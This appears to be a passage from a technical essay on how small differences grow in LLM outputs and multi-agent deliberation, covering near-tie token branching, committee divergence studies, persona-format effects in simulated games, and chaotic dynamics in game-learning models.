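A changed token may be a harmless synonym, or it may alter what the model or its readers do next. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) followed such changes through a committee of five agents, all running the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature 0. The agents spent 20 rounds discussing three designs for national health coverage and then chose one.

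Shimao and Khern-am-nuai first replayed parts of the discussion without changing anything, and all 1,280 replays matched token for token. This shows only that identical inputs give identical outputs, so they then disturbed the model's internal state at a single token and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. When the top candidates for the next token were nearly tied, the text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials, or about 12%. When one token was clearly ahead, it changed in none of 2,560. An eighth of the trials in each group were controls with no disturbance. In a separate test, disturbances aimed at narrowing the gap between the top tokens changed the text in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for equally large disturbances aimed at widening it. This is good evidence that the small gap itself makes the text sensitive to disturbance.

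They then followed 15 of the near-tie branches to the end of the discussion. The wording stayed different in all 15. In four of them a preference or decision changed, and in three the committee reached a different final decision.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected which branches to follow, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed token alters a decision. The disturbances were also artificial, with the largest as big as the internal state. Without the two largest sizes, the branching rate at near-ties falls to 3.7%. The contrast between near-ties and clear choices held on five other policy topics, but the full experiment used one model and one topic, and the main trials came from only five points in the discussion. The experiment also included no comparison with an agent working alone, so it cannot show whether interaction makes differences grow.

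### Waiting for a branch

Even a very small chance of branching at each token adds up over a long text. If every token has the same independent chance p of branching, the chance of at least one branch in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of branching at each token, p, is 1 in 10,000, a text of 1,000 tokens branches about 10% of the time. A text of 30,000 tokens, near the maximum that Yuan and colleagues allowed their reasoning models, branches about 95% of the time. If p were 0.19%, the rate that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, a text of 1,000 tokens would have an 85% chance of branching.

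Real texts do not follow the formula exactly, because the risk of branching is concentrated at certain points. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) tests a technique that speeds up a model by checking several guessed tokens at once, which changes the rounding. Of 2,700 texts of 100 tokens each, 94% matched the ordinary output. The other 161 came from only 45 of the 300 prompts, and those from the same prompt nearly always branched at the same token.

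Rounding noise hardly grows along a text. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's small model, it was only 18% larger at late tokens than at early ones. If the chance of a branch is proportional to the noise, noise ten times smaller makes the average wait for the first branch ten times longer, whereas in ordinary chaos an initial error ten times smaller extends the prediction horizon by only a fixed amount. More precise arithmetic can therefore postpone the first branch a great deal, but it does not remove a difference that already exists in the text, such as one changed word in a prompt.

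### Growth at finite sizes

The textbook Lyapunov exponent applies only to infinitesimally small differences, but at temperature 0, a difference too small to change any token produces the same text. If other agents receive only that text, the difference disappears. This cannot happen in Lorenz's equations, where two different states never become identical. Applied literally to text, the definition would give an exponent of minus infinity, which indicates perfect stability, even for a model that writes something entirely different when a user changes one word.

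Researchers met the same problem in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each hold one of a few values and change by a fixed rule. *From Newton to Cellular Automata* (2009) notes that the usual definition of the exponent cannot apply to completely discrete systems. A finite automaton must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat forever, but a forecaster who is unsure of the starting state can still become less certain over time. *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* lists at least three attempted substitutes, one of which measures how fast the region of cells that differ between two runs spreads.

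Another substitute comes from the study of turbulence. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, in *Predictability in the large*, introduced the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which measures growth separately for each size of difference. As Boffetta and colleagues describe the procedure, one starts two runs a distance δ apart and records the time τ that the gap takes to grow by a factor r, usually 2. One then resets the gap to δ, repeats this many times and averages:

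λ(δ) = ln r / ⟨τ⟩

Suppose two copies of an agent population differ in the opinions of 1% of the agents, and this share takes two rounds on average to double. The growth rate at that size is ln 2 / 2, or 0.35 per round. If going from 20% to 40% takes seven rounds, the rate at the larger size is only 0.10. The difference between two conversations is hard to shrink back to its earlier size, so experiments on agents would need new pairs of runs instead.

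### Fresh randomness at every token

Above temperature 0, the sampler adds randomness at every token, usually with a far larger effect than rounding noise. If there are two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1 point, two independent runs choose differently 39% of the time at temperature 1 and about 7% of the time at temperature 0.3. Their texts soon differ even if nothing amplifies the difference, so divergence between such runs alone does not show sensitive dependence.

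Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes text generation above temperature 0 as a random process. Its state is the whole context, and its noise level is the temperature, T. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, which Farid compares to a ball in a valley that random kicks may eventually knock out. If the repeated token's score is g points above its best competitor's, the chance of escape at each token is roughly e^(−g/T). For a lead of 3 points, that is about 5% at temperature 1 and 1 in 22,000 at temperature 0.3. In the small models GPT-2 and Pythia, escapes followed this formula, and the lead grew for a while as the loop repeated.

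Farid also notes two limits to the comparison with physical systems. A model has a fixed, fairly small number of layers, so long-run quantities such as Lyapunov exponents need short-run versions. The context also gains a token at every step, so the full state never repeats, and a loop can exist only in the most recent tokens.

With a fixed seed, the sampler uses the same random number between 0 and 1 at a given step in both runs. If rounding shifts the leading token's probability from 73.0% to 73.1%, the choice changes only when the random number falls between those two values, which happens on average once in 1,000 draws. Tiny differences therefore usually leave the choice unchanged here too, but a near-tie between tokens no longer makes a change especially likely. Xin and colleagues used batch-invariant routines to replay seeded runs exactly, even when other requests in the batch changed.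 Experimenters who cannot control the seeds also need to run the unchanged prompt many times to measure how much its output varies by chance.

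## Perturbation experiments: do differences grow when agents interact?

A perturbation experiment compares runs of a system that are identical except for one small, controlled change. In a population of AI agents, it can test whether a difference in one agent's text grows or fades as other agents read it and reply, which studies of a single model cannot do.

### Designing the experiment

The experimenter first has to choose how to measure the distance between two runs. It could be the share of agents that made different choices, the gap between average opinions, or the difference in meaning between the transcripts. These measures can give opposite results, since a committee may phrase its discussion differently every time and still reach the same decision.

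The next step is to measure the noise floor by running the unchanged population many times. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a study of language models that run the firms in a simulated supply chain, repeated games with the same prompts, seeds and settings. In one pair of games, the factory's bullwhip score, which measures how much more a firm's orders fluctuate than customer demand, went from 6.9 to 113.4. Anyone who had run only one batch of games would also have mistaken noise for evidence about how a fire affects the chain. In the first batch, the fire made almost no difference to one model's average factory score, although some failed calls had affected the games without a fire. In the second batch, it multiplied that score by about six.

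Once the noise floor is known, the experimenter saves the population's state, makes a copy, changes one thing in the copy and lets both run. The change should happen only once, because a new instruction that stays in every later prompt keeps influencing the agents, and the two populations can then move apart even if the agents don't amplify differences.

Both copies should also use the same random numbers, as far as the experimenter can control them. If each agent gets a new seed every round, based only on the agent's number and the round, one agent's longer reply doesn't shift the random numbers of all the others. Users of commercial systems usually cannot control the sampler this closely, so they need many runs of both versions. The experimenter records the distance between the copies after every round, because steady growth and a single early jump can produce the same final distance.

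The last step is to repeat the experiment without interaction, because small differences can also spread through a single agent's work. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of a coding agent that were identical until token 94. After that, their reasoning differed slightly, they took different first actions, and only one of them solved the task. So when a committee diverges, its members might have diverged just as much working alone.

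One way to remove interaction is to give each agent the recorded messages of the original run instead of live replies. The altered agent still reads its own changed text, but no other agent responds to it. Suppose the noise floor is zero, and after ten rounds the change has altered 12% of the votes in the live version and 3% in the recorded version. Interaction has then multiplied the difference by four. A ratio of live to recorded differences below one would mean that interaction had damped the change.

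### Committees that diverge from their own reruns

*Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how differences grow over time. Five agents discuss a policy question for 20 rounds. On each turn, an agent reads the last 15 arguments and a table of everyone's current position, then writes up to 110 words and divides a total weight of 1 among options A, B and C. After the last round, the agents vote privately and the majority decides. The 12 questions cover immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance.

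For most versions of the committee, Shimao and colleagues ran the same discussion 20 times at temperature 0 on commercial systems. They changed nothing between runs, so the differences came from the providers' servers, mainly from the rounding effects described in the previous section. When they sent a single prompt to GPT-4.1-mini 20 times, the text and the stated preferences varied in about 40–50% of trials.

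To compare two runs, they averaged the five agents' preferences in each and measured the straight-line distance between the averages. If one committee's average is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three options and another's is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. The overall distance in round t is the average over all pairs of runs:

D(t) = 2/(R(R−1)) · Σ ‖p̄ᵢ(t) − p̄ⱼ(t)‖

Here R is the number of runs, normally 20, and p̄ᵢ(t) is the average preference in run i. The sum covers each pair of runs once, which makes 190 pairs for 20 runs. If D(t) grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so they fitted a line to log D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. The line's gradient is the divergence slope, and ln 2 divided by this slope gives the doubling time. The results for a question about health coverage were as follows.

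| Committee | Slope per round | Doubling time | Growth over the 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5-fold |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5-fold |
| Five models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5.0-fold |
| Five models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4-fold |

The roles were a chair and four advocates, for welfare, rights, equity and security. Shimao and colleagues conclude that assigning roles and mixing models each make a committee less stable, but that their combined effect is not the sum of the two.

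Their wider results support only part of this. In single-model committees at temperature 0, all 12 questions gave positive slopes with and without roles, so some divergence is normal. But roles raised the slope for only six questions. The effect of mixing models is also hard to isolate, because the mixed committee may have diverged because it included less stable models, rather than because its models differed from each other. The single-model committees used GPT-4.1-mini, which was unusually stable on at least one question. When the committees discussed immigration without roles, the slope was 0.0045 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.0693 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the mixed committee.

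The final decisions give a more direct measure of unpredictability. On the immigration question, nine of the 20 identical runs with roles ended in a decision other than the most common one. Without roles, all 20 reached the same decision.

Much of this instability came from the chair, whose instructions were to combine the others' views and move the group toward consensus. The chair changed its preferred option 2.76 times per run on average, while every other role averaged less than one change. When Shimao and colleagues kept the agent but deleted its instructions as chair, the slope on the immigration question fell from 0.0838 to 0.0304, and all 20 runs reached the same decision. The typical committee then took 16 rounds to form its first majority, up from two. Deleting the instructions also lowered the slope for the other four questions, but the effect was statistically clear for only two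 of the five questions.

Shorter memory also reduced divergence. Showing agents the last three arguments instead of 15 lowered the slope for all four questions tested, and showing only the last one lowered it for both questions tested. This fits the idea that differences grow as agents keep rereading and answering one another's text. But the agents still saw the table of current positions, so shortening their memory did not remove interaction.

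To test a deliberate perturbation, the group also wrote the immigration question in six ways, such as in legal or conversational language, and ran each version once. Two of the six committees (33%) chose a different option from the other four, compared with 45% among runs in which nothing had changed, so the experiment gives no evidence that the wording mattered. The slope across the six versions was 0.030, which Shimao and colleagues take to mean that rewording is a smaller disturbance than server noise. But each reworded run also contained server noise. The low slope could instead reflect having only six runs, or a larger initial gap between them, which would leave less room for growth.

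That slope of 0.030 is almost the same as the slope for the committee without a chair, which reached the same decision every time. The slope alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the decision is predictable.

### Exponential growth or accumulated noise

Shimao and colleagues interpret a positive slope as exponential divergence. To check that a slope was not due to chance, they shuffled the order of the rounds within each run 2,000 times and recalculated the slope each time. The real slope on the immigration question was far steeper than the shuffled ones. This shows that the runs moved apart over time, but any steady rise, exponential or not, would pass the same test.

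The distances grew too little to show whether the growth was exponential. The error in Lorenz's rerun doubled about ten times in forty days, whereas the most stable committee would need 31 rounds to double its distance once and met for only 20. Halfway through, an exponential curve for D(t) and a straight line with the same start and end points would differ by about 2% for that committee, 11% for the one with roles, and 34% for the five-model committee without roles. Twenty runs might be enough to distinguish the two only in the last case.

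An even simpler process, a random walk, gives similar slopes. Server noise enters at every call, not just at the beginning. If the agents don't amplify this noise, and it moves each committee's average by a small, independent random step every round, the distance between runs grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Between rounds 3 and 20 it grows by √(20/3), or about 2.6-fold, and a straight line fitted to its logarithm has a slope of 0.051. The two committees with roles had slopes of 0.0541 and 0.0519. If the distance grew in proportion to the number of rounds, the fitted slope would be 0.102, higher than any of the four observed slopes. So none of the observed slopes requires exponential growth or any amplification.

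Amplification could still be real, so this does not show that the committees were random walks. The method could even understate amplification, because distances on this scale have a maximum. Two committees can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, and if 20 runs split as evenly as possible among the three extreme positions, D(t) is only 0.99. Growth has to slow as distances approach such a limit, as in the equation Lorenz fitted to weather forecasts in 1982. Fast growth could also have happened before round 3, where the fit begins. When agents had roles, the typical committee on the immigration question had its first majority by round 2.

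The slopes are also imprecise. Shimao and colleagues measured the slope for the immigration committee with roles at eight temperatures and found no statistically significant trend. But the slope was 0.0400 at a temperature of 0.0001 and 0.0879 at 0.00001. At both temperatures, the sampler picks the top token except in extremely close ties, so the committees should have behaved almost identically. The difference of 0.048 between their slopes is larger than the 0.032 difference that the group attributes to roles on the health question.

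Shimao and colleagues describe their use of the term "chaos" as empirical and do not claim to have proved chaos in the strict sense. They call the slope an "annealed instability index". In physics, "annealed" means averaging first and taking the logarithm afterwards. A Lyapunov exponent averages the growth rates, whereas the logarithm of an average distance depends mostly on the pairs that are furthest apart.

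This matters when runs split into groups that favour different options. Suppose two runs are 0.05 apart if they favour the same option and 0.6 apart if they do not. If one of the 20 runs is in the minority group, D(t) is 0.105. If nine are, it is 0.337. The average distance more than triples because runs jump from one group to the other, without any pair drifting apart gradually. Jaca and colleagues saw similar jumps inside a single model.

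In the follow-up by Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, described in the previous section, 16 continuations without any change matched the original discussion exactly to the end, so noise did not accumulate. When changing one token led to a different decision, the change must therefore have caused it. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai did not fit a growth rate to the differences. To test whether interaction amplifies them, they propose comparing committees whose members share a transcript against both lone agents and committees whose members share nothing.

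### The format of a persona

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of this kind, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each condition had 30 games of ten rounds.

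Every agent had a persona, a short description telling it to act as a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote the persona as plain prose, as a bullet list and as a small table, with nearly the same words in each. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose version and 23.0% with the bullet list, a difference of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3).

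For comparison, the same models played against four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one, called tit-for-tat, copied the opponent's previous move. The table below gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the persona changed from prose to another format. The figures for the programs are the average size of the change across all four, ignoring its direction.

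| Model | Bullet list, against programs | Bullet list, against a copy | Table, against programs | Table, against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction can amplify the effect of one harmless rewording and damp the effect of another, even in the same model. With the bullet list, interaction amplified the effect in GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku and Gemini and damped it in DeepSeek. With the table, it damped the effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, still amplified it in Gemini, and made no detectable difference in DeepSeek.

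Ye and colleagues also varied the description of the game and the format in which agents saw past rounds. Together with the personas, this gave 12 pairs of wordings for each of four models, or 48 comparisons. Interaction amplified the effect of wording in nine, damped it in 15 and made no detectable difference in 24. These counts are rough, because the comparisons overlap and the confidence intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons. Still, they do not support a general rule that interaction amplifies differences. The amplified effects were among the largest.

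GPT-5.2's results suggest one way both outcomes can arise. With prose or a table, two copies cooperated in 97–98% of rounds, even though the two formats led to very different behaviour against the programs. Perhaps two agents that begin by cooperating keep each other cooperating, which hides any difference in how willing each would be to cooperate with another partner. If the bullet list makes one agent defect early, its partner may retaliate, and the pair can get stuck defecting. If so, interaction would erase differences that don't tip a pair from cooperation into mutual defection and enlarge those that do.

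The comparison with programs is flawed, however, because both players had the new persona when two copies played each other, but only one did against a program. Part of the apparent amplification may come from changing two agents instead of one. Changing the persona of only one copy would separate this effect from the effect of interaction. Tit-for-tat also responds to its opponent, so the games against programs involved some interaction.

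The shift of 75.2 points is the difference between two configurations, averaged over ten rounds, with the persona in the prompt throughout. The gap could have been as large in the first round as in the last, so it doesn't show growth over time and can't be used to estimate a doubling time or prediction horizon. It is more relevant to Lorenz's forecasts of the second kind, which concern the effects of changed conditions. A forecaster who simulates agents with a prose persona when the real ones have a bullet list could be wrong from the first move, and measuring the agents' current state more precisely would not help.

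In a second experiment with a larger group, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted, reposted and replied for 15 rounds on a simulated social network. When Ye and colleagues changed the personas from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but the same agent to respond to only 55.1% of the time. They also responded more often to agents whose opinions differed from theirs. Assortativity, which is 1 if agents respond only to others who share their opinion and 0 if opinion makes no difference, fell by 0.194.

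Claude Haiku agents chose the same person at a similar rate, 59.3%, but their assortativity changed by only 0.002. Many individual choices can therefore differ while a collective measure barely changes. It is less clear how many of those differences the new format caused. Matched seeds fix the simulator's random draws but not those inside a commercial model, so two runs with the same personas might also disagree often. The agreement rate also counts actions with no target, such as new posts, as disagreements.

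Ye and colleagues propose a robustness audit for such simulations. Their checklist, TRAILS, has five categories for how a prompt presents information and eight for the simulation's design, such as the model, memory and network. Researchers state their claim, choose what to vary, decide in advance what must stay the same for the claim to hold, and report the results. They then label the claim robust, limited in scope, dependent on the implementation, or inconclusive. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper, argues that claims meant to guide policy need the strictest audits.

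The audit was designed for simulations of people, where a persona's bullet points correspond to nothing in the real world, so a result that depends on them is an artefact. But in a population of AI agents, the prompts are part of the system being forecast. If agents behave differently when their owners write bullet points, a forecaster needs to know how many owners do so.

### Conversations that settle

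Other experiments in 2026 found that long conversations between models tend to settle. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran three conversations with each of five models. In each conversation, three agents talked for 1,000 rounds without a topic or goal. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their messages soon stopped moving further from where it began. Separate runs with the same model also stayed fairly close in meaning.

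Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to keep the conversations varied, including higher temperatures, larger groups, mixtures of models and outside disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably widened the range of coherent ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased one model's vocabulary about 36-fold, but the range of meaning shrank. This is direct evidence that highly random word choice need not produce large differences in what a conversation is about.

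The results also show why experiments need a version without interaction. A single model that kept reading its own output settled in a similar way, so the agents' influence on one another may not cause the settling.

Kong and colleagues used the first 50 rounds of a conversation to predict how far in meaning it would eventually settle from its starting point, with an average error of 0.060. The actual distances averaged 0.192, with a standard deviation of 0.056 across runs. Guessing the average every time would probably have done about as well, so data from the early rounds may have improved the forecast little.

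Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied where conversations settle. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, represented each reply's meaning and style as a list of 384 numbers, and subtracted the average for each topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies began near those of other models and moved toward a region typical of that model. Repeating some debates with three different seeds and replacing the opposing roles with neutral ones both led to similar regions.

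Ko and Geiping also report a separation score, but it is weaker evidence than the repeated runs that the regions are real. The score is the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the first model's replies. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score can therefore never fall below 1, and two groups that overlap completely and have equal spreads score 2. The models' scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and most were close to 2 or below it.

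When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated its own copy. The figure ranged from 68% for two small GPT models to slightly below zero for Grok and Gemini. Influence was also unequal. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku often does, while Haiku moved less toward its partners than any other model did. Knowing which models take part therefore helps predict a conversation's style many turns ahead, even if nobody can predict its wording.

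Ko and Geiping found that Grok agents with opposing roles came to write in similar ways while still disagreeing about the topic. Committees like those Shimao and colleagues studied might also settle into a familiar style of discussion in every run and still split over the decision.

A system with more than one possible end state can also shrink differences in a quantity at some times and amplify differences in the same quantity at others. If a committee is firmly heading for option A, the effect of changing one word will probably fade, but if the committee is evenly divided between A and B, the same change may decide the outcome. Experimenters therefore need to make changes at many points in a discussion, because a single average growth rate would hide the few moments when the outcome is still open.

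## Chaos in agents that learn from one another

The experiments on committees of language models could not show whether differences between runs grow exponentially. Mathematicians and physicists have shown that such differences can grow exponentially among much simpler agents, which play the same game repeatedly and shift toward the moves with the highest payoffs. Each agent's payoffs depend on what the others do, so every adjustment changes what the others learn next.

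### A game and a learning rule

In rock-paper-scissors, a win pays 1 point, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing. Suppose that two players, Alice and Bob, each have a probability of choosing each move. After every round, both calculate what each move earns on average against the other's probabilities. Under a rule called multiplicative weights updating, a player's new probability of choosing move i is

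xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t)·e^(εuᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ(t)·e^(εuⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the average payoff of move i, and the step size ε determines how strongly the players react to one round. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let ε be 1. Alice starts by choosing all three moves equally often, while Bob plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Rock earns Alice 0 on average against Bob, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. Her probabilities become 33% rock, 42% paper and 25% scissors. Bob's moves all earn 0 against Alice's even mix, so he changes nothing in this round. In the next round Alice plays paper more often, so Bob's probability of rock falls to 44%. As Bob plays less rock, paper becomes less profitable for Alice, and each keeps adjusting to the other.

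They would stop if both chose each move a third of the time. That is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

As the step size shrinks toward zero, the rule turns into the replicator equation, which biologists use for the shares of competing types in a population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Here ū is the player's average payoff over all moves, so moves that do better than average become more common. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this equation as the small-step limit of standard reinforcement learning rules. In both versions, the players respond to each other's probabilities and not to individual random moves, so the learning is deterministic and any unpredictability in it does not come from chance.

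### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) applied the replicator equation to two players of rock-paper-scissors. When ties scored zero, the players' probabilities of choosing each move went around the equilibrium in a regular way without ever reaching it, and the motion was not chaotic.

They then changed the ties, so that one player gained 0.25 from a tie and the other lost 0.25. They later raised both amounts to 0.5. The game was still zero-sum, meaning one player's gain was always the other's loss. The first player started with 50% rock, between 1% and 5% paper, and the rest scissors. The second started with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The table gives the largest Lyapunov exponent for each starting mix.

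| First player's initial probability of paper | Ties worth 0.25 | Ties worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | about 0 | 0.012 |
| 5% | about 0 | about 0 |

An exponent of 0.049 means that small differences double about every 14 units of time. One unit lasts 1/ε rounds, so for players with a step size ε of 0.01, doubling takes about 1,400 rounds.

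When ties were worth 0.25, starting with paper played 3% of the time led to chaos, but starting with 4% did not. Sato and colleagues found that there is a regular trajectory arbitrarily close to any chaotic one. A forecaster with slightly imprecise measurements may therefore not know whether errors will grow exponentially.

They also conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at a Nash equilibrium or in chaos. If a player learns in a regular way, an opponent who can extrapolate will notice the pattern and exploit it, and neither equilibrium nor chaos leaves such a pattern. They did not prove the conjecture, but if it is right, more capable agents will not necessarily be easier to forecast.

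Adding a third player can also produce chaos. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports a positive Lyapunov exponent for ordinary rock-paper-scissors when each of three players plays both of the others.

### Memory, payoffs and the number of players

Real players forget, and most games have more than three moves. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 moves each. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it by

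Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α)·Qᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t)

The player then chooses move i with a probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ). The memory loss α is the share of the old score that is lost each round. At α = 0.01, a payoff counts for half as much after about 69 rounds. The intensity of choice β acts as the step size, and if α is 0 the rule is the same as multiplicative weights updating.

Galla and Farmer drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed during play. They varied Γ, the correlation between the two players' payoffs, from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated). Players with short memories in nearly zero-sum games settled on fixed strategies. Players with long memories and unrelated payoffs usually ended up in repeating cycles or chaos. In the most complex cases, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time and then suddenly become common. The motion also had too many dimensions for any observer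 to collect enough past data to forecast it from similar situations.

Sato and colleagues found chaos in a zero-sum game, the type of game in which Galla and Farmer later found the most stability. The results differ because the players in the earlier work forgot nothing. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) reports that learning by two players in a large random zero-sum game becomes chaotic only as memory loss approaches zero.

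Their main result is that more players make settling harder. For games with very many moves and unrelated payoffs, they calculated that p players settle on a single outcome only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718 and β is in units adjusted for the size of the game. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.5 for 101. Below it, players with opposed payoffs become chaotic. Players with aligned payoffs and long memories settle instead, but on one of many possible outcomes, depending on where they started.

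Sanders and colleagues could test this only in small games, because ten players with ten moves each would need a table of 100 billion payoffs. They simulated games with two to five players, and in the five-player games each player had only four moves. The unstable region grew with the number of players, as predicted, although the results matched the prediction less closely in games with few moves. They counted a run as chaotic if it had not settled or begun to repeat after 500,000 steps, so the count could include some runs that were just very slow to do so. They report that separate calculations of Lyapunov exponents confirmed chaos in most cases.

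The assumption of random payoffs matters more for agent populations. In these games, when one player changes its move, everyone gets an unrelated new set of payoffs. On a social network or in a market, an agent's payoff often depends on only a few partners, or on how many others do the same thing, so the formula is weak evidence that large agent populations in general will be chaotic. But *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) finds complex learning dynamics in another game, based on a model of disordered magnets, where players generally fail to learn the best strategies.

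Galla and Farmer point out that someone who knows a game's payoff correlation and the players' memory loss and intensity of choice can predict whether learning is likely to settle. This is a forecast of the second kind, and it doesn't require simulating any trajectories.

### Why expanding volumes imply sensitive dependence

The Lyapunov exponents above come from simulations. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved that small differences grow exponentially under multiplicative weights updating in almost every two-player zero-sum game. The exceptions are trivial games in which each player has a move that is always best. They proved this by following a set of starting points and measuring its volume.

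Matching pennies is the simplest example. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Two numbers, one for each player, describe the state of their learning. Each number is the player's running score for heads minus their score for tails, where a running score is ε times the total payoff so far. A small disc in the plane of these two numbers can represent all the starting states a forecaster cannot tell apart.

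The replicator equation moves the disc around the equilibrium without changing its area. Players who learn in rounds keep moving in one direction for a whole round, even though the best direction is already turning. They therefore drift slightly outward, like someone who tries to walk around a circle in straight steps. The formula in the proof implies that, near equal play, each round multiplies the area by 1 + ε².

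With a step size of 0.1, the area grows by 1% per round, or about 21,000-fold in 1,000 rounds if the disc stays near equal play. A shape with 21,000 times the disc's original area must be at least √21,000, or about 145, times as wide. Some pair of starting states must therefore end up at least 145 times the disc's original width apart, which is sensitive dependence. This minimum width doubles about every 139 rounds. With a step size ten times smaller, 0.01, doubling takes about 13,900 rounds, a hundred times as long.

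Chaos can occur even when the volume of a set of starting states does not grow. In the game that Sato and colleagues studied, this volume stays constant, but differences between starting states grow because the set stretches in one direction while it shrinks in another.

The theorem also covers other learning rules, networks of many players and step sizes that slowly decrease. But it applies only while every move has at least some minimum probability, and Cheung and Piliouras show that every region contains starting points from which play eventually breaks this condition. The theorem also concerns running scores rather than behaviour. If heads leads tails by 10 in one run and by 20 in another, the player chooses heads almost every time in both, so a large difference in scores between runs may have no visible effect. Running scores can also grow without limit, whereas chaos in the usual sense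 requires bounded motion.

### Chaotic traffic with a predictable average

Routing games show that unpredictable moves can have a predictable average. In the simplest version, a very large number of drivers choose between two roads every day, and each road becomes slower in proportion to its traffic. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road and b the share at which both roads are equally fast. If everyone uses multiplicative weights updating, the next day's share is

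x / (x + (1 − x)·e^(a(x−b)))

The number a is larger when there are more drivers or they react more strongly. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) proved that the equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)).

Suppose b is 70%, which puts the threshold at about 9.5, and 20% of drivers start on the first road. With a = 5, the share on that road rises to 75% the next day, then falls to 70% the day after and stays there. With a = 20, drivers overreact, and the share jumps to 99.98%, falls to 93% and then 12%, and eventually settles into a three-day cycle of about 13%, 99.99% and 97%.

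If a rule of this kind has a three-day cycle, it also has cycles of every other length and exhibits Li–Yorke chaos. In this kind of chaos, there are infinitely many starting shares for which any two trajectories keep coming arbitrarily close together and moving apart again. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the rule is chaotic in this way for every b other than 50% once a is large enough. Some starts can still be predictable. At a = 20 the rule is chaotic, but a start at 20% leads to an easily predicted cycle. For some other values of a, the simulated shares never settle into a cycle.

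Chotibut and colleagues proved that the long-run average share of drivers on the first road is exactly b for every value of a and every start with some drivers on each road. The three-day cycle and the chaotic trajectories both average 70%.

The average delay, unlike the average share, is higher than at equilibrium, because crowded days add more delay than quiet days save. In the three-day cycle it is about 78% higher, so a forecaster who knew only the average share would badly underestimate it. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* likewise finds that average performance suffers when chaos arises among drivers who learn at different rates. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, chaotic players still earn the equilibrium payoff on average.

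Long-run average costs can still be predictable if one calculates them from how often a chaotic trajectory visits each range of shares, as Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) do in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*. For some values of a and b, they found more than one set of long-run statistics, and the starting share determines which applies. Lorenz called such systems intransitive.

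### Language models in repeated games

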